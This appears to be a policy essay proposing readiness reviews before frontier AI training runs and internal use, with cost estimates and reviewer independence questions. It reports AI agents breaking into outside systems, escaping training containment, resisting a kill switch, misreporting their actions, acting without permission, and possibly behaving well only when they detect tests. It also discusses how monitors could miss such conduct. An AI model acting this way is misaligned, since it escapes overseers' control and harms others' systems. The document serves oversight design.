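After pausing work in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed checks to run before continuing a model's training or letting employees use it. Some of these checks resemble parts of a readiness review.

### What companies must already do

Most AI safety rules concern public release, but a check at that point comes late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. The main rules and company policies cover these earlier stages unevenly.

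| | Before or during training | Before internal use | Before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assess risks during development and continue only if the company judges them acceptable | The same test, though models kept off the EU market largely escape it | Report on the model's risks to the EU's AI Office |
| California's law | No specific check | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and send the state regular summaries | Publish a report on the model |
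| New York's law, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| OpenAI's policies | Safeguards if a model reaches the "Critical" level; a safety case for reinforcement learning (RL) runs | Safety review | Safety review, and safeguards from the "High" level upwards |
| Anthropic's policies | Public reports that weigh risks against benefits; first risk assessments of training | First risk assessments of internal use; trial of a 14-day wait planned | Public reports that weigh risks against benefits |

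Companies can voluntarily use the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The two American laws work mainly through disclosure. A company must explain how it manages the danger, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to train a model or use it internally. The company also has some say in what the rules cover. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how OpenAI applies the California law and the EU rules, the risk process covers models released to outsiders, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight.

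Company policies can go further than the law, but the company can also rewrite them. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises public reports on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, and aims to have outsiders review them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy has no gate before release and no longer commits the company to keeping the practical ability to pause. Anthropic paused some work in 2026, so it evidently kept some of that ability, but its managers could choose not to pause next time. METR (2025) summarises a company framework with a firmer rule, which allows development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable. Outside assessment "may" inform that decision, so the company can still make it alone.

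Companies typically test their models during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These tests mostly measure what a model can do. A readiness review would also examine the people and equipment around the model.

Software firms already hold similar reviews for other reasons. At Amazon's cloud business, a team about to launch a service goes through an "operational readiness review", a list of questions drawn from past outages, such as whether staff would notice a fault quickly and could undo a bad update. Amazon designed the questions to keep its services running, and the team largely answers them itself. An AI company could also turn every incident into a question for the next launch, but it would need people outside the team to check the answers.

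### Proposals from researchers and companies

Much current thinking starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy.

OpenAI turned the idea into guidelines in September 2026, eight days after a model in training had reached the internet. They cover only RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they do not extend to internal or external deployment. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a fuller account of the procedure:

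1. The team responsible for the run writes a safety case covering alignment, containment and monitoring.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to it.
3. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, a high-priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the training automatically.
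5. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run.

Senior leaders also answer for the run in their performance reviews, and auditors get enough access to verify the case. The written dissent is the most useful part because someone is assigned to disagree from the start, whereas under DOE's orders a reviewer who disagrees can record it at the end.

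The weakness is that the reviewers and veto-holders all work for OpenAI, and the research head will usually want the run to go ahead. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He wants an attempted escape to count as an incident even when a control blocks it. He thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is today but still fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them, and by November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

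Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants some checks to become law. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a link between capability and safety. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it started developing a model or tried to deploy one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed organisation would check the company's work and stage simulated cyberattacks to test how well it protects its models from theft.

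These proposals would apply earlier in AI development than Anthropic's previous ones. In June, Anthropic (2026) asked for mandatory tests, published results and an agency with the authority to act on them, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the deployment of dangerous models. By November, Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block training.

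To limit self-improvement, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build later ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The company has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said it would wait longer if progress by then was unsatisfactory. Anthropic has not published a measure of satisfactory progress.

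OpenAI had already called for mandatory national requirements in September (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards are good enough each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom reports that their post leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

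Other critics reject any approval process that leads to a more powerful model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI that humans cannot control. A readiness review can't settle that dispute, just as K-Reactor's reviewers couldn't decide whether the country needed the reactor.

### When a review would be necessary

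Neither company's proposals clearly provide for an independent team to watch the staff and equipment at work just before a run starts. A gate on DOE's pattern would add that. It could apply when any of these is true:

- The run will use at least twice as much computing power as the company's largest earlier run of the same kind.
- The starting model has reached the company's highest risk level in some field, or tests suggest that it may have.
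- The model will get a new kind of access, such as the live internet or real user accounts.
- Engineers have replaced or substantially changed the sandbox, the monitors or the shutdown system.
- The company has stopped this run, or one like it, because of a confirmed safety problem.
- Employees are about to use a new model for practical work, or to use it for the first time in building its successors.

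Computing power is easy to measure, but the right multiple to use as a trigger is a guess. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that one ability, learning from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It infers that the risk could change over a threefold increase or less, so a twofold trigger leaves a small margin.

A direct measure of capability would be a better trigger if outsiders could check it. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning in steps, InfoCom reports. OpenAI's published scores also come from internal code that outsiders can't verify. If perplexity were the only trigger, a company could avoid a review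 by relying on scores that only it can check. The list includes new access and new equipment because outsiders can confirm them more easily.

An AI company could adapt DOE's startup notification report to check exemptions from review. Every quarter the company would list all the large runs it plans, including those it believes need no review, with a reason for each. The official who approves the list could then question an exemption months before the run starts.

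### What has to be ready

Before the review could begin, the company would have to meet prerequisites that someone can check:

- The safety case and the dissent are complete, with written replies.
- A small pilot run with the same tools has finished, and staff have explained everything unexpected in it.
- Engineers have closed each escape route that testers found, and somebody else has tried it again.
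- Everyone on the on-call roster has passed a shutdown drill.
- The head of the run has signed a statement that it is ready.

The signature is meant to stop managers from using the reviewers to find out what is still missing, which is the reason the Board gave in 1992.

The core requirements would then cover six subjects. For each, the reviewers would read records and also watch something happen.

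| Core requirement | Records | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | A list of every service the model can reach | A model at least as capable as the one in training tries to get out |
| Monitoring | Past alerts, including those that staff dismissed | Staff plant forbidden actions in a test run, and reviewers count how many the monitor catches and how quickly |
| Training tasks | A sample of tasks and grading rules, including some that earlier reviews had flagged | Reviewers try to earn a high score without doing the task |
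| Security | Who can copy or alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | A simulated theft |
| Staffing | Rosters, qualifications and written authority to stop a run | Interviews on every shift |
| Shutdown | The procedure and its time limit | An unannounced stop of a live pilot run |

OpenAI already does something close to the containment demonstration when it has its own models attack its sandboxes. The reviewers could use the same models but choose the targets themselves.

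Reviewers would need to time the whole monitoring process, from when a concern surfaces to when somebody stops the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the model's activity at every token, the small unit of text in which a model works, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have about an hour before anybody stops it. That may be acceptable in a sealed sandbox but far too long for a model that can reach other companies' systems.

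Shutdown drills deserve particular attention because a "kill switch" reportedly failed to stop a rogue agent in a recent incident. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* (2026) attributes this account to David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left. A good drill would also require staff to list everything the model had been used for, such as producing training data or grading other models. Under OpenAI's guidelines, staff should easily be able to identify all such uses of a misaligned model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

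### Who reviews and who approves

A team of about a dozen could cover the six subjects. No member could belong to the management chain responsible for the run or the next product release, and at least half should come from outside the company. The team would need specialists in computer security and machine learning, and people who have reviewed the operation of hazardous plants. An interviewer who knows how night-shift crews behave doesn't need to understand how a model works to notice that the person on call is afraid to stop it.

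The team would sort its findings by criteria written in advance. A finding would be pre-start if the fault could let the model act outside the sandbox without anyone noticing, if it could delay a shutdown, or if the safety case relies on the faulty control.

Suppose staff stop the pilot run within 40 seconds during the day, but at night the on-call engineer lacks permission to issue the command and waits 25 minutes for a colleague who has it. That is a pre-start finding, and to close it the company would have to grant the permission, find out who else lacks it, explain why the roster had not shown the gap, and repeat the drill on every shift. If a weekly summary also left out one rarely used tool that the live monitor covered, the reviewers could make that a post-start finding.

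OpenAI's vetoes are worth keeping, but they don't make anyone responsible for giving approval. Each of the three veto-holders can assume that another has checked more carefully, so a run can start because nobody objected. One named person should have to sign the approval. The chair of the board's safety committee would be a better choice than a research executive, because the committee does not run the training schedule. But directors also answer to shareholders, which matters more since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in an offering that raised $81 billion. For models at the highest risk level, a government agency could therefore receive the report and have a fixed number of days to object, which would require a law. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt development temporarily.

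The company would publish the approver's name, the date of approval and the number of findings of each kind, none of which would help a competitor or an attacker. It could keep the details of open weaknesses private until it had fixed them.

### Scaling up and starting again

Approval would cover a small start, perhaps a tenth of the run's planned computing power, with the run pausing at hold points set at, say, a quarter and a half. At each one, staff would check three measures against limits written before the run began: how many planted actions the monitors missed, how often the model tried to leave its sandbox, and how often it recognised that someone was testing it. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend tracking that recognition and setting a level that blocks further progress.

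CERN could calculate how the danger grew with the current in its magnets, but nobody can yet make a similar calculation for a model in training. A hold point would let staff examine fresh evidence, but the next stage could still surprise them.

Internal deployment can also grow in steps. A few trained employees would use the model first, while it had no access to company messages or production code, and then a department would. Researchers would use it to build later models only after another check. Anthropic's 14-day wait falls just before that last step. If reviewers worked during the wait, their checks would add little delay. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would leave ample time for a three-week review.

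After an incident, the rules would need to separate false alarms from real failures. If every automatic pause led to a three-week review, staff would soon learn to avoid pausing. The person on call could clear a false alarm with a written reason, and the reviewers would read a sample of those reasons later. When a model had actually crossed a boundary, the run would stay stopped until:

- staff had found the cause and looked for the same fault in every other run;
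- they had traced what the model's outputs were used for;
- reviewers had repeated the incident against the repaired controls, many times, because a model may behave differently on each attempt;
- reviewers had also tested at least one control that the incident did not involve;
- someone at least as senior as the person who ordered the stop had approved the restart, and the company had announced it.

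The fourth condition is a guard against fixing only the last failure, a risk with the test that Anthropic modelled on its July incidents.

### What the gate would cost

In this invented example, a company makes 20 large runs a year. Each uses 25,000 chips for 40 days, and each chip costs $2 an hour whether or not it is in use. The chips cost $1.2 million a day per run, or $960 million for the year's runs. A review takes three weeks, which is DOE's current norm, and the chips sit idle during it. Four of the 20 runs trigger a review, and the company's own staff give the other 16 a one-day check.

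| | Review every run | Review only runs that meet a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | 20 | 4 |
| One-day checks | 0 | 16 |
| Idle days | 420 | 100 |
| Cost of idle chips | $504 million | $120 million |
| Share of the year's computing bill | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| Review team's working days | 3,600 | 720 |

Reviewing everything would raise the computing bill by about half, and one team could not do it, because 20 three-week reviews take 60 weeks. In each review, twelve people working 15 days at $2,000 a day each cost $360,000, while the idle chips cost $25.2 million, or 70 times as much.

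The company would therefore gain most by keeping the chips busy with low-risk work while the reviewers read documents and write their report. The chips would then be idle only during the middle week, and the cost would fall to $168 million for reviewing every run and about $53 million for reviewing the four.

Reviews could also save money by preventing halts. Suppose the company has five such groups of chips, at $6 million a day in all. An 11-day halt, as long as OpenAI's in September, would cost $66 million if the chips could do nothing else. Targeted reviews would pay for themselves by preventing two such halts a year, and reviews of every run by preventing eight. If only the middle week was idle, those numbers would fall to one and three. This estimate leaves out the harm to other people when a model breaks into their systems, and preventing that harm is the main reason to have a gate.

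Targeted reviews need good triggers, because the money saved is not worth it if the dangerous run is among the 16 that got a one-day check. The reviewers could pick two of those 16 at random for a full review, which would add 40 idle days and $48 million in costs. The company would not know in advance which two, so it would have less to gain by describing a risky run as routine.

Companies may worry more about the lost time than the money. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Three weeks is half that, and a rule that bound every company would delay them all. Investors seem to tolerate some delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports, although they were also recovering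 from a fall the week before.

### Hazards that appear during a run

A reactor's designers know roughly what it will do when it starts. A training run, however, is meant to give a model abilities and habits it did not have before, so a review at the start will soon be out of date. For example, no inspection before training could have found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra would do worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions, or that it would press ahead with tasks without asking permission.

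The objection holds for the model, but the review mainly covers the controls. Before the run starts, reviewers can confirm that the monitors catch planted misbehaviour and that the night shift can stop the run. Those checks are useful however the model turns out. Reviewers would then examine the model itself at the hold points and in the second review, before internal use. OpenAI found Astra's faults in internal testing at about that stage. It hopes to train the same base model further, so a failed check on a starting model would be a sensible addition to the list of triggers.

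This reply weakens as models become more capable. A monitor that catches every planted action today may miss a method the model invents halfway through the run, and a model that recognises a test may behave well at each hold point. Planted actions measure only how well the monitors catch the kinds of misbehaviour that people have thought of. The only protection against other kinds is containment that holds even when the monitors fail, so reviewers should be strictest about containment.

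### Reviewing without an agreed safety basis

DOE's reviewers compare a plant with its approved safety basis. AI companies have no equivalent that regulators or rivals accept. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases that it was probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety in the real world. It hoped for a clear argument that others could check and, ideally, an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

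A review without a sound analysis behind it could approve a well-run plant with the wrong controls, as the LHC's relief valves showed. A review could also become mere paperwork. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the regulator and another for itself.

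Many of the questions in a readiness review don't depend on a theory of AI risk. Reviewers can test whether the stop command halts the run within the time limit and whether the model can reach an outside server. HB-Line, the Idaho waste plant and WIPP all had safety analyses, and reviewers still found much to criticise in training, procedures and start-up plans. A review team that watched what the staff did would also rely less on the company's two documents.

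Standards can supply some of the rest. When the engineering firm Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety case for driverless trucks, it could compare the case with published industry standards and federal guidance, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*. The AI industry is only beginning to write its own standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body by early 2027, and OpenAI wants international standards to define good evidence and set a minimum rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Existing methods may not transfer easily. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about one system in a given context, so a case written for a model in a sealed sandbox shows little about the same model on an employee's laptop.

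Until there is an agreed basis, the reviewers should claim less than DOE's reviewers do. They could conclude that the controls in the company's safety case exist and work, and list the dangers it does not address, but they could not honestly conclude that the run is safe. The approver should have to accept the remaining uncertainty in writing.

### Models that change too often

DOE's reviewers assess plants that change little in a year, while an AI company may change its training tasks every week and release a new model within a month of the last. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thinks that help from AI is much of the reason. Edge Case spent three months on Aurora's safety case, and an AI company might have finished with a model before a review that long ended.

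But much of what the reviewers would check is shared across runs, including sandboxes, monitors, on-call staff and shutdown systems. After one full review of these, the next could be shorter and concentrate on what had changed. Between reviews, the company would need to put each change through a short written test of whether it affects a control that the safety case relies on. At Y-12 in 2003, software changes could bypass such a test. That gap would matter more at an AI company, where nearly everything is software.

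Training tasks are harder to review, since they differ from run to run and a bad one can teach a model to cheat. Reviewers can't read them all, but they could test a sample and check the process that certifies the tasks. Anthropic rebuilt its own certification process during its April freeze.

Some changes will still be too fast for any review to follow. If a company can't hold its controls steady for three weeks, its reviewers can't know which version they are approving. WIPP's reviewers had this problem in 2016. Declaring readiness later would have solved it, and an AI company in that position should also wait.

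### Reviewers who depend on the company

Most people who understand frontier training work for the companies that do it or want access to those companies' models. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors, described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how this limits a review. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, while the research group Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

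In thezvi's view, this falls far short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is the main job of a readiness reviewer. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They had a grievance, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

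Financial and personal ties create other problems. Goodfire, another of the four assessors, will mainly produce findings for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. In the trucking review, Aurora's chief executive sat on the board of Edge Case, though the companies said he had no influence on the findings.

DOE's experience suggests that reviewers can come from the same industry if they don't answer to the managers under review. At Los Alamos, the criticality experts on the federal teams came from other sites. AI companies could lend engineers to each other's reviews, although that would raise questions about trade secrets and competition law. A standards body or agency could choose the team and pay it from a levy on all the companies, so that reviewers wouldn't have to please any one company to get their next contract. The terms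 of the review could give reviewers the right to pick their own samples, speak to any employee in private and publish their overall conclusion, even if the company redacts the supporting evidence.

The shortage of expertise affects only part of the work. Robinson argues that AI companies should rely on safety specialists from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, who already know how to build redundancy into a system and plan for failure. These specialists could immediately judge the drills, the rosters and the closure of findings. Judging whether a model is hiding its intentions takes skills that few people have, and several of those people work for the organisations that OpenAI has just let in. A government agency would have to compete with the companies to hire them. Even NNSA, which recruits from a far older speciality, has struggled to fill its oversight posts at Los Alamos.
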